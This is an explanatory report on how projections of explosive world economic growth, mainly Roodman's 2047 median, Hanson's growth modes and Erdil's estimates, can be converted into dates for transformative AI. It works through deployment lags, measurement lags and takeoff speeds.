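# From a projected growth explosion to a date for transformative AI

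## The two dates and the steps between them

Some models of long-run economic history project that the world economy will start to grow explosively within a few decades, and people who study AI have used those projections to estimate when very powerful AI will arrive. The best-known projection has a median year of 2047 for the growth explosion. Turning that year into a date for AI takes several more steps, each of which can move the answer by years or decades.

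The curve shows gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a series that starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion (four million people living on about $400 a year each, in 1990 prices) and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019. GWP doubled fifteen or sixteen times in those twelve thousand years. The latest doubling took nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019, while the earliest must have taken millennia.

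Doubling times are often easier to grasp than percentages. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output would double in about 23 years at that rate, compared with a little over two and a half years at 30% annual growth.

### Why a growth curve can end on a date

Under exponential growth the percentage rate stays fixed, so the doubling time never changes. World output has not behaved like that over the long run. The larger the economy has become, the faster it has doubled, on average. Hyperbolic growth is the simplest mathematical form with this property. Its growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

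g = s × Yᴮ

Here g is the growth rate, Y is GWP, and s and B are positive constants. (If B were zero, the growth rate would be constant, as in the exponential case.) If B is 1, each doubling of the economy also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and these times add up to 40 years. The economy would therefore double infinitely many times before year 40, and the curve has no finite value at year 40.

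Year 40 is the divergence date in this example, the year in which the fitted hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. For any positive B, that date is 1/(B × g) years away, where g is the current growth rate. This formula follows from the solution in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

Nobody expects infinite output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI, growth and existential risk, gives the usual view that a literal singularity is physically impossible but a strong acceleration of growth is not. Some of the dates at which fitted growth curves become infinite have already passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and, evidently joking, predicted a "doomsday" of infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. Population growth had peaked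 in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020. Another hyperbola, in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), matches world GDP from year 1 to 1973 very closely (R² of 0.9956) but becomes infinite in 1987. More recently, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) extrapolates the hyperbolic stretch of the data to a population singularity in 2030, but the title refers to a peak, which shows that the extrapolation carries little weight as a prediction.

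One reason for the infinities is that the equation lets every gain in output feed back into growth instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and Roodman notes that such lags are enough to prevent an infinity, though the numbers can still get very big. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that models of self-improving AI use the same family of equations. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) takes one such model, in which AI capability reaches infinity in finite time, and proves that any fixed delay between an advance and its deployment, however short, keeps capability finite forever. Capability still grows very fast, and in the long run its number of digits multiplies by a roughly constant factor per delay period. The theorem concerns AI research and not GWP, but a smooth hyperbola for GWP also leaves out the time that technology takes to spread, so anyone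 who uses it to date transformative AI has to add that time separately.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. This threshold is extreme, but it is finite and an economy could in principle cross it, which makes it more usable than the divergence date. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the years left until divergence. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so growth reaches 30% roughly six years before the divergence date. Even before AI enters the calculation, "the year of the explosion" can therefore mean either the year growth passes 30% or the year of divergence.

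### Defining the AI by what it can do or by what it causes

The other date is when the AI arrives, which depends on what counts as arrival. One approach is to define it by ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, but exact definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects several. OpenAI's requires doing "most economically valuable work" at human level, while another requires matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In principle, one could check whether a system meets either definition by testing it, without looking at the economy, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can settle the matter for broad, real-world abilities.

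Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy instead defined transformative AI (TAI) by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists have since adopted this definition, for instance in Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecast of TAI for Open Philanthropy in 2020, translated it into a growth rate. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra explained that growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. A second tenfold acceleration, starting from today's 2 to 3%, would mean 20 to 30% a year. In an earlier interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra expressed the same idea in doubling times, with the economy doubling in two and a half years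 instead of the current 25 or so.

In Cotra's written definition, TAI is software that would cause the tenfold acceleration if people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable" to do so. *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post that converts the growth curve into an AI date, quotes this condition.

The condition changes the date. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2035 that would raise world growth to 30% if everyone who could profit from using it did so, but firms need ten years to adopt it that widely. World growth in 2035 is still 3%, but by Cotra's definition TAI arrived that year, a decade before growth reaches 30%. That growth might never come, because, as Cotra told the Future of Life Institute, developers might use such systems for other purposes, such as military advantage, and the world would then not see their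 full effect on output. Cotra's definition dates TAI to when systems that could cause the acceleration first exist. This report calls that the capability date.

The same definition includes a rule of thumb that if someone develops TAI in year Y, the world economy more than doubles by year Y + 4. The arithmetic is right, since four years of 20% growth multiply output by 2.07, and the rule illustrates well how demanding the definition is. But it can mislead as a forecast, because it would require all the profitable uses to begin more or less at once. Anyone who uses it to convert between the two dates is therefore assuming almost no delay between capability and use, perhaps without noticing.

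AGI and TAI need not arrive together. Cotra thinks a transformative system could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, far better at some things and with gaps elsewhere, which would put TAI before AGI. AGI could also come first, if machines that can do all cognitive work leave growth at 5%. The two terms are not always kept distinct. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines TAI by ability, as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and refers to the economic effect only in the words "if implemented". Its list of expected arrival dates for TAI runs from 2027 to 2047. The 2047 date comes from a survey of AI researchers, which, according to Sarma and colleagues, asked about an ability, namely machines outperforming humans at every task. It matches Roodman's 2047 by coincidence.

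(For someone trying to reduce the risks from AI, the date to plan around may be different again: the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to do so.)

### From a capable system to a growth figure

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often run together. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then widely used products and workflows take it up. Later its effects on productivity, labour markets or security become large enough to measure. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may therefore both be right. For growth dates it helps to divide the last stage further, which gives this chain:

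capable system exists → wide use → higher real output → higher measured output → growth of 30% a year

The deployment lag is the time from the capability date until use is wide enough to change total output. Buying access to the software is probably the quick part. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", in which a general-purpose technology can require large investments in reorganisation and other intangible capital before any measured gains appear. The time spent reorganising is part of the deployment lag. The J-curve also adds to the measurement lag, the time from a change in real output until official figures show it, because the statistics at first leave out much of this investment even though it is a kind of output.

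Measurement lag includes two delays, and the conversion has to account for only one of them. The first is that official figures are published late and then revised. In October 2026, the IMF was still forecasting growth for 2026, and it had raised its forecast from 3.0% to 3.1% since July. This delay matters to someone watching for the explosion, but it doesn't change the year in which a future historian's table will place it. The second delay, which does matter for the conversion, occurs when the table records a gain under a later year than the one in which it happened. A curve fitted to such tables is affected only by this second delay.

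Run backwards, the chain becomes a subtraction:

capability date = date of the growth threshold − measurement lag − deployment lag

In an invented example, a fitted curve reaches 30% growth in 2050 and diverges in 2056. Measured output trails actual output by two years, and wide use of AI trails capability by eight. Actual growth therefore reaches 30% in 2048, and capable systems first exist in 2040. A reader who took the divergence date as AI's arrival date would place it sixteen years too late.

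The capability date depends on the assumed deployment lag. It moves to 2048 with no lag and to 2023, which is already past, with a lag of 25 years. Someone who accepts the 25-year lag but believes that no system with that capability existed in 2023 must reject the 2050 growth date. Knowledge of present-day AI can therefore rule out some combinations of growth date and lag, even though the formula has no term for it.

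The eight-year deployment lag in the example also has to cover the rise in growth from 3% to 30%, which would hardly happen overnight. The first effect on output might come within a year or two of release, but use might have to spread for another decade before growth reached the threshold. For the subtraction to work, the lag has to last until use is wide enough to raise growth to that threshold.

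### What the subtraction takes for granted

The formula gives a date for AI only if AI is both necessary and sufficient for the explosion and the lag is known.

A growth curve contains no information about computers, so it can help date transformative AI only if a growth explosion requires AI. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion, but this is a judgement added to the model afterwards. Davidson gives a reason for it. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that can stand in for human workers and researchers would restore the loop, but so might other things. Cotra points out that an extrapolation of growth could implicitly be a forecast of mind uploading, in which human minds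 run on computers at high speed. If something like that drove the explosion, subtracting a lag from the growth date would give a precise year for transformative AI even though AI had no connection with the explosion.

Sufficiency means that capable AI, once widely used, leads to explosive growth without anything else being needed. Under Cotra's definition this is automatically true, since a system that would not accelerate growth tenfold in wide use is not TAI. But this also means nobody can be sure whether a new system qualifies when it first appears. For AGI, sufficiency is a claim about the economy that could be false. The objections Davidson considers include that a few tasks resisting automation might hold back everything else, and that research might yield less and less for the same effort. Davidson still finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible, though far from certain. Suppose AGI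 arrives in 2035 and growth takes off in 2070, after cheap robots or some new source of energy. Most of the 35-year gap would then be spent waiting for the robots or the energy, and nobody could have predicted it by studying how quickly firms adopt software.

The lag is uncertain in sign as well as length, because weaker AI might speed up growth before the system in the forecast exists. Cotra says in the AXRP interview that the forecast is for when someone could afford to train a single transformative model, but that a set of more specialised models might together transform the economy sooner. If such a set brought growth to 30% in 2045 and the single general model followed in 2048, the lag for that model would be minus three years, and subtracting it would correctly put the AI date after the growth date. The sign also depends on how the AI is defined. Cotra's TAI can be a collection of programs,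 so the specialised models of 2045 would already qualify, and the lag could not be negative for TAI, though it could be for AGI. On either definition, weaker systems might raise growth from 3% to, say, 8% well before TAI exists.

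## Reading an AI date off long-run growth curves

One way to estimate an AI date is to subtract a lag from a growth date, usually Roodman's median of 2047. That year depends on which decades go into the fit, and an AI date taken from the same curve also depends on which point on the curve marks the arrival of AI.

### How Roodman's model arrives at 2047

Roodman multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. Up to 1400 the population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Income figures are scarcer. The economist Angus Maddison estimated them for the years 1 and 1000 and then from 1500 onwards, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption is sometimes wrong. Average income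 in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. To allow for such errors, Roodman gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

The model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes change over very short intervals and includes random shocks:

dY = (sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

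The first term is the hyperbola of the previous section, with a growth rate of s × Yᴮ. The δ term lets productive capacity decay or grow at a constant rate, and dW is a random shock at each instant, scaled by σ. Shocks carry forward because a bad century lowers GWP, and a lower GWP grows more slowly. Roodman describes alternative histories in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years early or no one ever invents it.

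Roodman fits the equation by calculating the probability of each observation given the one before it, then choosing the parameters that make the whole series most probable. With GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, s is 0.000147, B is 0.552 and σ is 0.00457, while δ is so close to zero that it has little effect. At the 2019 GWP of 73,640, these values imply growth of about 7% a year, varying randomly by about 10 percentage points from year to year. Actual world growth has been around 3% and much steadier. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the growth term so that the equation would have an exact solution, and he warns that this may misstate how random history has been.

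When Roodman runs the fitted equation forward from 2019, the probability that divergence never comes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, and half of the simulated histories diverge by 2047. The 95% range for that median is plus or minus 16 years, or 2031 to 2063. This range covers the error in estimating the median, not the spread of individual histories. With the parameters held at their best estimates, Roodman's formula implies that 10% of histories diverge by about 2041 and 90% by about 2056. Both ranges assume that the equation is the right one.

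The choice of data strongly affects the projected date. Roodman fitted four versions of the series and got medians of 2041, 2047, 2060 and 2073. The preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE, after the birth of language, and keeps roughly one observation per decade after 1950. Using every year since 1950 instead moves the median from 2047 to 2073. Roodman thins the data because annual figures contain short-term swings around a trend, which would bias B downwards. The argument is fair, but thinning also removes many observations from decades of slow growth, and Roodman calls the preference mild.

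Errors in the ancient data, such as the estimate of world output in 5000 BCE, affect the date much less. Roodman scaled the whole series down and then up by its estimated uncertainty, which is a factor of about 2.7 for the earliest figures and close to 1 for recent ones. Scaling down moved the median only from 2047 to 2050, and scaling up moved it to 2043.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) fits similar curves and gets a similar date for the singularity, 2052, plus or minus 10 years, for both population and output. This is weak confirmation, since both projections draw on much the same historical estimates. Roodman's fit to population alone gives a median of 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen so far.

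In May 2026 Roodman posted the technical paper on a public preprint server without updating the forecast. The text is still dated 15 June 2020, and the headline estimates match those of the 2020 post. The data still end in 2019, so the 2047 figure takes no account of what has happened to the world economy since then. The abstract did change. The 2020 version opened with general questions about economic history, while the new one contrasts the model with the conventional view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

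### Kokotajlo's conversion

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, used the model to estimate dates for transformative AI in *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* He used a ruler to read the dates off Roodman's chart of simulated futures.

Kokotajlo first found that the median path reaches ten times 2019 GWP in 2040, give or take a year. He then measured the path at 2037 and found it a third of an order of magnitude lower, which is about one doubling. World output therefore doubles between roughly 2037 and 2040. That satisfies Cotra's four-year rule of thumb, so Kokotajlo dated TAI to 2037.

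For earlier dates, Kokotajlo used the shading of the chart, in which each band holds 5% of the simulated histories. About 10% of them reach near-infinite GWP by 2037 and about 20% by 2040. On the median path, TAI came ten years before divergence, so he shifted these dates ten years earlier too. That gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2027 and 20% by 2030. He called this last step perhaps too hasty, but the mathematics supports it for smooth curves.

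If T is the divergence date and t the current year, the growth rate is 1/(B(T − t)), as before, and GWP itself follows

Y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

In Roodman's fit, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold, so 3.5ᴮ = 2 and B = ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55.

Doubling times follow from the same solution. GWP doubles whenever the number of years left before divergence shrinks by a factor of 2ᴮ, or 1.46, so a doubling that begins with L years left takes L × (1 − 2⁻ᴮ) years, or about 0.32L. This doesn't depend on T, so every curve with the same B begins its three-year doubling the same number of years before it diverges, whether it diverges in 2040 or 2140. Random shocks make the timing less regular, but a constant gap of about ten years is a reasonable approximation.

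The arithmetic also shows how many different dates a single curve can supply:

| Point on the curve | Years before divergence | Roodman's preferred fit | Fit with annual data after 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-year doubling begins | 12.6 | 2034 | 2057 |
| A three-year doubling begins | 9.5 | 2037 | 2061 |
| Growth reaches 30% a year | 6.9 | 2040 | 2064 |
| Output becomes infinite | 0 | 2047 | 2073 |

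The second column uses B = 0.55. The last column uses the lower B of that fit, 0.43, which stretches the intervals by about a quarter. (Growth of 30% over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 26%, which is why the threshold falls nearly seven years before divergence. Putting 30% straight into the formula gives the rougher figure of six.)

Read literally, Cotra's rule gives 2034, because from that year on the economy doubles within four years. Kokotajlo got 2037 because he set the end of the doubling at 2040, the year of tenfold output, though tenfold output is not part of the definition of TAI. The choice of point on the curve moves the date by up to thirteen years, while the choice between annual and ten-yearly data moves it by more than twenty, whichever point one picks.

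None of these dates account for a deployment lag. If we subtract the eight-year lag used in the earlier invented example, the preferred fit would put capable systems between 2026 and 2039, depending on the row.

Another date for 30% growth, 2043, comes from Tom Davidson, who used the stochastic model rather than the smooth curve. It is the median over many simulated histories, each with its own shocks. The history with the median date for 30% growth need not be the one with the median divergence date, so the two medians need not be seven years apart. The length of the simulation's steps may matter more. A simulation moves in discrete steps, so growth feeds back less often than on a continuous curve, where it does so at every instant. If growth feeds back only once a year, even the smooth curve that should diverge in 2047 doesn't reach 30% growth until 2043. This effect alone could therefore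 explain the difference.

Kokotajlo didn't think anyone should forecast TAI this way. He considered the model inferior to forecasts like Cotra's, which use more relevant information, and thought it useful mainly for answering people who say that TAI would be unprecedented or contrary to historical trends. He also disagreed with the definition of TAI he had used. He thought the point of no return is what matters for planning, and that it could easily come several years before or after TAI as defined here.

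World growth is already far below what the early end of his distribution implies. It would now be about 16% a year on a smooth curve that diverges in 2037, and about 13% on one that diverges in 2040. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026. Barring an enormous shock, the curves behind the 10% and 20% figures have therefore already failed. TAI could still arrive in 2027 or 2030, since by Cotra's definition it can exist before growth responds, but the growth curve no longer gives any reason to expect it that soon.

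### Why the date keeps receding

Kokotajlo's most serious warning was that the model's projected date has moved steadily later in recent decades, after fits made through most of the twentieth century had put the divergence in the first half of the twenty-first. Kokotajlo compared this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Roodman's estimates show the same drift. The preferred method gives a median of 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so nineteen more years of data moved the date sixteen years later.

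The formula explains most of this. At a given level of GWP, the curve implies a growth rate, G, and a time until divergence of 1/(B × G) years. If the economy actually grows at a lower rate, g, then after a year the time left has shrunk by only g/G of a year, so the divergence date is 1 − g/G of a year later than before. With G at 7% and g at 3%, the date recedes by four sevenths of a year, or about seven months, every year.

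If world output has grown by 3% a year since 2019, the same equation now gives a median of about 2051 instead of 2047, with no change to the parameters. The time left would keep shrinking very slowly, with half of the original 28 years still remaining after about 42 years of steady 3% growth.

GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With the parameters fitted in 2000, that growth would have moved the projected date from 2031 to about 2040. Refitting the model delayed it another seven years, because the extra decades of slow growth lowered the estimate of B from 0.595 to 0.552.

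The model's errors come in runs, which is a more serious problem than an occasional slow decade because the model already includes random shocks. Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each observation, then checked where the observation fell among the simulated outcomes. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. If the equation were right, these positions would be independent from one date to the next, but the formal test for independence gives a p-value of 0.007 in the preferred fit. Growth was faster during the industrial revolution than the equation allows for, and it has been slower recently, so the economy seems to have persistent fast and slow spells that the model leaves out.

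Kokotajlo sensibly suggested in response that the median should move well past 2037 and the spread should widen considerably. On his view, the present slow spell will probably continue and the projected date will keep slipping, but the economy could enter a fast spell at any moment, possibly because of TAI. If so, the year projected from the curve at any given time contains little information, though the claim that faster growth is possible still stands.

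### Starting the curve from actual growth

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, addressed the same fault more directly in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). According to Davidson, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, but Roodman's model gives a median of 7% for 2020, even with data through 2019. This is because the model derives growth from the level of GWP and ignores recent growth rates. GWP in 2020 was far above its twentieth-century average, so the model gives a far higher growth rate too.

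This makes a large difference to the date, because growth of 7% is already halfway to the TAI range. Rich countries grow at about 2% a year. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%. On a hyperbola the early doublings are much the slowest. The time needed to go from growth rate g₀ to growth rate g₁ is

(1/B) × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁)

With B at 0.55, growth takes about 65 years to rise from 2% to 7% and about 18 more to reach 24%. Roodman's model starts at 7%, so it leaves out the first and longer of these periods.

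Davidson therefore forced the model to start from lower growth in 2020 and looked at when it reached 30%. The formula gives roughly the same answers:

| Growth in 2020 | 30% growth by the formula | Median in Davidson's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (unadjusted) | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (recent world average) | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% (rich countries) | 2105 | about 2110 |

The formula gives a somewhat early date in every row, but it captures the size of the shift. Davidson used two methods for the 2% case. The one in the table multiplies the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step. The other gives medians from 2120 to 2140, depending on a timescale that Davidson chose arbitrarily.

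The adjusted curves no longer fit the past. Multiplying growth by 2/7 makes the equation match the growth of rich countries in 2020, but it also cuts growth to less than a third of the fitted rate at every other level of GWP. Davidson didn't present the adjustments as improvements to the model, and he noted that they go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. But he gave the adjusted dates more weight than the original ones.

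That seems right for the next few decades. A forecast that starts with more than twice the actual growth rate has gone wrong before it begins. The harder choice is between 2% and 3.5%. World growth is faster than growth in rich countries largely because poorer countries are catching up, and catching up has to end at some point, which favours the lower figure. If one simply starts from the 3.1% forecast for 2026, the formula reaches 30% in about 2079. A reader who accepts hyperbolic growth and asks only that the curve begin where the economy is now should thus expect explosive growth in the last third of this century or the early part of the next. (Davidson also argues that the model cannot date advanced AI at all, which is a separate objection from its starting point.)

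### Growth as a series of modes

All of these dates assume that growth accelerates continuously. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, instead fits two million years of world output with a succession of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Hanson labels the three modes so far hunting, farming and industry.

In the simplest version, total output is a sum of exponentials. Each mode has been growing at its own fixed rate from the beginning, but the faster ones started too small to notice. Industry in the year 1000, for example, was a negligible part of output but had a short doubling time. Eventually the faster mode overtakes the slower one, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises to a new plateau. Hanson's other version allows a new mode to either replace the old one or complement it. In that fit, farming replaced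 hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution the smoother of the two transitions.

According to Hanson, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Continuing the pattern "weakly suggests", in the abstract's words, that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. In an earlier forecast, a 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson put the switch within about 50 years and the new doubling time between one month and four years. The shift from months to days between such similar analyses gives some idea of how little two past switches can constrain a forecast.

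The two shapes are more similar than they look. If every mode lasts for about nine doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, each mode is a hundredth as long as the one before. After an industrial era of 135 years, the next mode would last about 16 months and the one after it about five days. These durations add up to a finite total, so an endless series of modes also reaches infinity on a particular date, as Roodman points out.

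Hyperbolic and growth-mode models have different implications for dating AI. If growth is hyperbolic, today's growth rate shows how far away the explosion is, so decades of 3% growth is evidence that it is distant. If the economy is in a growth mode, we should expect steady 3% growth right up to the switch to the next mode. The slow period that fits Roodman's model poorly is therefore consistent with Hanson's, but it doesn't help predict when the switch will happen.

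The historical record doesn't show which shape of growth curve is right. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that the modern phase is much shorter and faster than the earlier ones, but says this could result from either continuous acceleration or a fundamentally new mode of growth. Growth between the start of farming and the industrial revolution was slow and perhaps chaotic, and the data on it are poor.

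### Erdil's estimate of when the present mode ends

In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's growth modes to estimate how much longer the industrial mode will last. He measured time in doublings of output instead of years. By Hanson's figures, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.5. Erdil estimated that the industrial mode had gone through about ten so far.

Erdil assumed that the number of doublings in a mode follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of the mode ending in the next doubling is the same however long it has already lasted. Nobody knows that chance, so Erdil began with a standard prior meant to express ignorance, and updated it on the two completed modes and on the ten doublings that the present one has survived. The three numbers add up to 26.4, and the result has a simple form. The probability that the present mode lasts for more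 than x further doublings is

(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For x = 2 this is 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of a switch within two doublings, or about 40 years, matching Erdil's figure. Erdil also gave a median of about seven more doublings, using a rougher calculation. One switch in about ten doublings implies a 10% chance per doubling, and at that rate the cumulative chance of a switch passes one half after seven. The full formula gives a median of about eleven. At twenty years per doubling, the two medians are 140 and 220 years away.

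Counting from 2022, the formula gives about a 9% chance of a new growth mode by 2047, whereas half of Roodman's simulated histories have diverged by that year.

Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional, enormously long modes. The same steps then give about a 5% chance of a switch within two doublings and a median of roughly 175 further doublings. That would multiply world output by a 53-digit number, which is implausible as a central forecast. Erdil preferred the exponential distribution for this sort of reason. The number of doublings is already a logarithm of output, so a heavy tail in doublings means an absurd tail in output.

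Another objection is that modes may have a typical length. The two completed modes lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and two draws from an exponential distribution would be that close only about 9% of the time. If modes tend to end after eight or nine doublings, the industrial mode, which has lasted for ten, is overdue to end, and Hanson's expectation of a switch within decades looks more plausible than Erdil's wait of a century or two. But Erdil also tested a gamma distribution, which can represent a typical length, and reported somewhat later dates, so the late forecast may not depend on the exponential assumption. Two completed modes are too few to say much more.

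The count of ten doublings is doubtful. In Roodman's data, GWP rose from $741 billion in 1820 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is only 6.6 doublings. Part of the gap probably comes from the series by Brad De Long that Hanson used. De Long added an extra quadrupling, or two doublings, between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Correcting for this only raises the 14% from Erdil's formula to 15%, but it matters a lot for someone who believes that growth modes have a typical length. The industrial mode would then be at about 6.9 doublings today. At the present pace, it would reach the length of the farming mode around 2040 and that of the hunting mode in the early 2070s.

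Erdil treated the 14% as a starting point, to be revised using what is known about AI. Raising the probability of a switch within two doublings to 50% would require evidence about six times more probable if the switch were near than if it were far off. In 2022, Erdil judged the evidence to be far weaker than that. The factor of six follows from the growth record, but Erdil was judging the AI of 2022, so a reader today has to judge the evidence again.

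A switch to a new growth mode may come with little notice. Erdil estimates that past switches became visible less than half a doubling time ahead, which today would mean less than ten years. If the economy then moved to a doubling time of a few months, it would pass every threshold in the first table almost at once, so the choice of threshold might hardly matter. The choice would matter at the slow end of Hanson's 1998 range, where the economy doubles every four years. That is growth of about 19% a year, just short of Cotra's rule for TAI, and an economy that stayed at that rate would never reach 30%. The growth record also does not identify what would cause a new mode. Erdil gives 65% odds that it would be AI, if one came within a century or so, but that estimate rests on a judgement about technology.

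## Which comes first, powerful AI or faster growth

Subtracting a lag from the projected date of a growth explosion only works if capable AI comes first and growth responds to it. Something other than AI might start the explosion, or weaker AI might raise growth years before the forecasted system exists. AI might also determine the future before growth changes at all.

### Whether anything but AI could start the explosion

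In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo considers whether technologies other than AI, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, could speed up the world economy. He thinks they might in principle, but are unlikely to within about twenty years. He sees robots and automation as better candidates, but they would need advances in machine vision, motor control and following instructions in ordinary language, which are all advances in AI. He concludes that growth will accelerate some time after AI becomes capable of accelerating it.

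Kokotajlo doesn't give a calculation, but a simple one supports him on fusion. Suppose energy accounts for a tenth of world spending. If it became free, people could spend that tenth on other things, and output would rise by roughly 11%, which is less than four years of ordinary growth at 3% a year. The true gain would be larger because people would find new uses for free energy, but it would still come only once. To keep growth at 30% a year, a technology has to speed up the rate of improvement.

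Davidson's alternatives to AI do better on this point because they work by adding people. Human cloning could restore the old loop between output, population and ideas by making population grow as fast as the economy could support. The loop could also return if output limited population again, for instance because groups with large families came to make up most of humanity. But both routes are slow. A cloned child needs about twenty years to become a researcher, and in that time an economy growing at 30% a year doubles more than seven times. Population growth could explain an acceleration over a century or two, but it fits badly with an explosion around 2047.

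Copying people as software would remove the delay. Hanson has long considered brain emulations a likely source of the next growth mode. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Once one exists, a firm can run as many copies as it can buy computers for.

Whether mind uploading is an alternative to AI is debatable. Cotra treats it as a separate cause of the growth explosion, but an emulation could do all the cognitive work that people do, so it would pass a test for AGI based on ability. If emulations caused the explosion, a growth curve might give roughly the right date for "AGI" even though everyone studying machine learning had been following the wrong technology.

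If a new growth mode begins within a century or so, Erdil gives 65% odds that AI will drive it. Erdil reasoned that whatever is going to take over the economy should already be growing fast and have a plausible way to keep growing, and in 2022 thought that only AI research met both conditions. But nobody could have identified industry this way in 1400, because it wasn't growing particularly fast then. Erdil therefore leaves most of the remaining 35% for technologies that nobody can identify yet.

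Erdil's view is closer to Kokotajlo's than it looks, because Kokotajlo was thinking about the next twenty years and Erdil about the next hundred. A technology nobody has thought of is unlikely to transform the world economy by 2047, so for an explosion that early, the odds for AI should be well above 65%. AI has also advanced a great deal since Erdil made that estimate. If the explosion comes around 2110, as in Davidson's adjusted simulations for rich-country growth, the comparison with 1400 is much stronger.

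Erdil also considered the reverse case, in which something else makes growth explode and AGI follows. He finds it hard to imagine that AGI would then take long to arrive, since even a tenfold rise in the growth rate would greatly shorten the wait. For example, suppose AGI will arrive once the world economy is big enough to pay for the necessary research and computers, and that this would take sixty years at 3% growth. Output would grow about sixfold in that time, and at 30% growth it would take only about seven years to grow as much.

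If growth reached 30% in 2050 for reasons unrelated to AI, AGI might arrive in 2057. If AI caused the growth and wide use took eight years, capable systems would have existed in 2042. The growth date would be within a decade of the AI date in both cases, but AI would come after the growth in the first case and before it in the second. This makes the growth date somewhat more useful than it first seemed, though the 2057 calculation is optimistic. Experiments take time and researchers need training, so a sixfold increase in money wouldn't immediately produce sixty years of progress.

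### Slow takeoff and the early growth signal

Even if AI causes growth to accelerate, the acceleration might come before the most capable systems exist. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), set out this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

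Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. These doublings require annual growth of 19% and 100%. Even the slower one is about six times the current rate and roughly meets Cotra's rule of thumb for TAI.

Roodman's hyperbola passes this test easily. With B at 0.55, the four-year doubling runs from 12.6 to 8.6 years before the divergence date, and the first one-year doubling begins 3.2 years before it. If the curve diverges in 2047, output doubles between 2034 and 2038, and the first one-year doubling starts around 2044. Any smooth hyperbola with B below 2 gives a slow takeoff, because each doubling takes 2⁻ᴮ times as long as the last, and the four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins if this ratio is more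 than a quarter. Someone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect growth to depart from the curve that gives the 2047 date.

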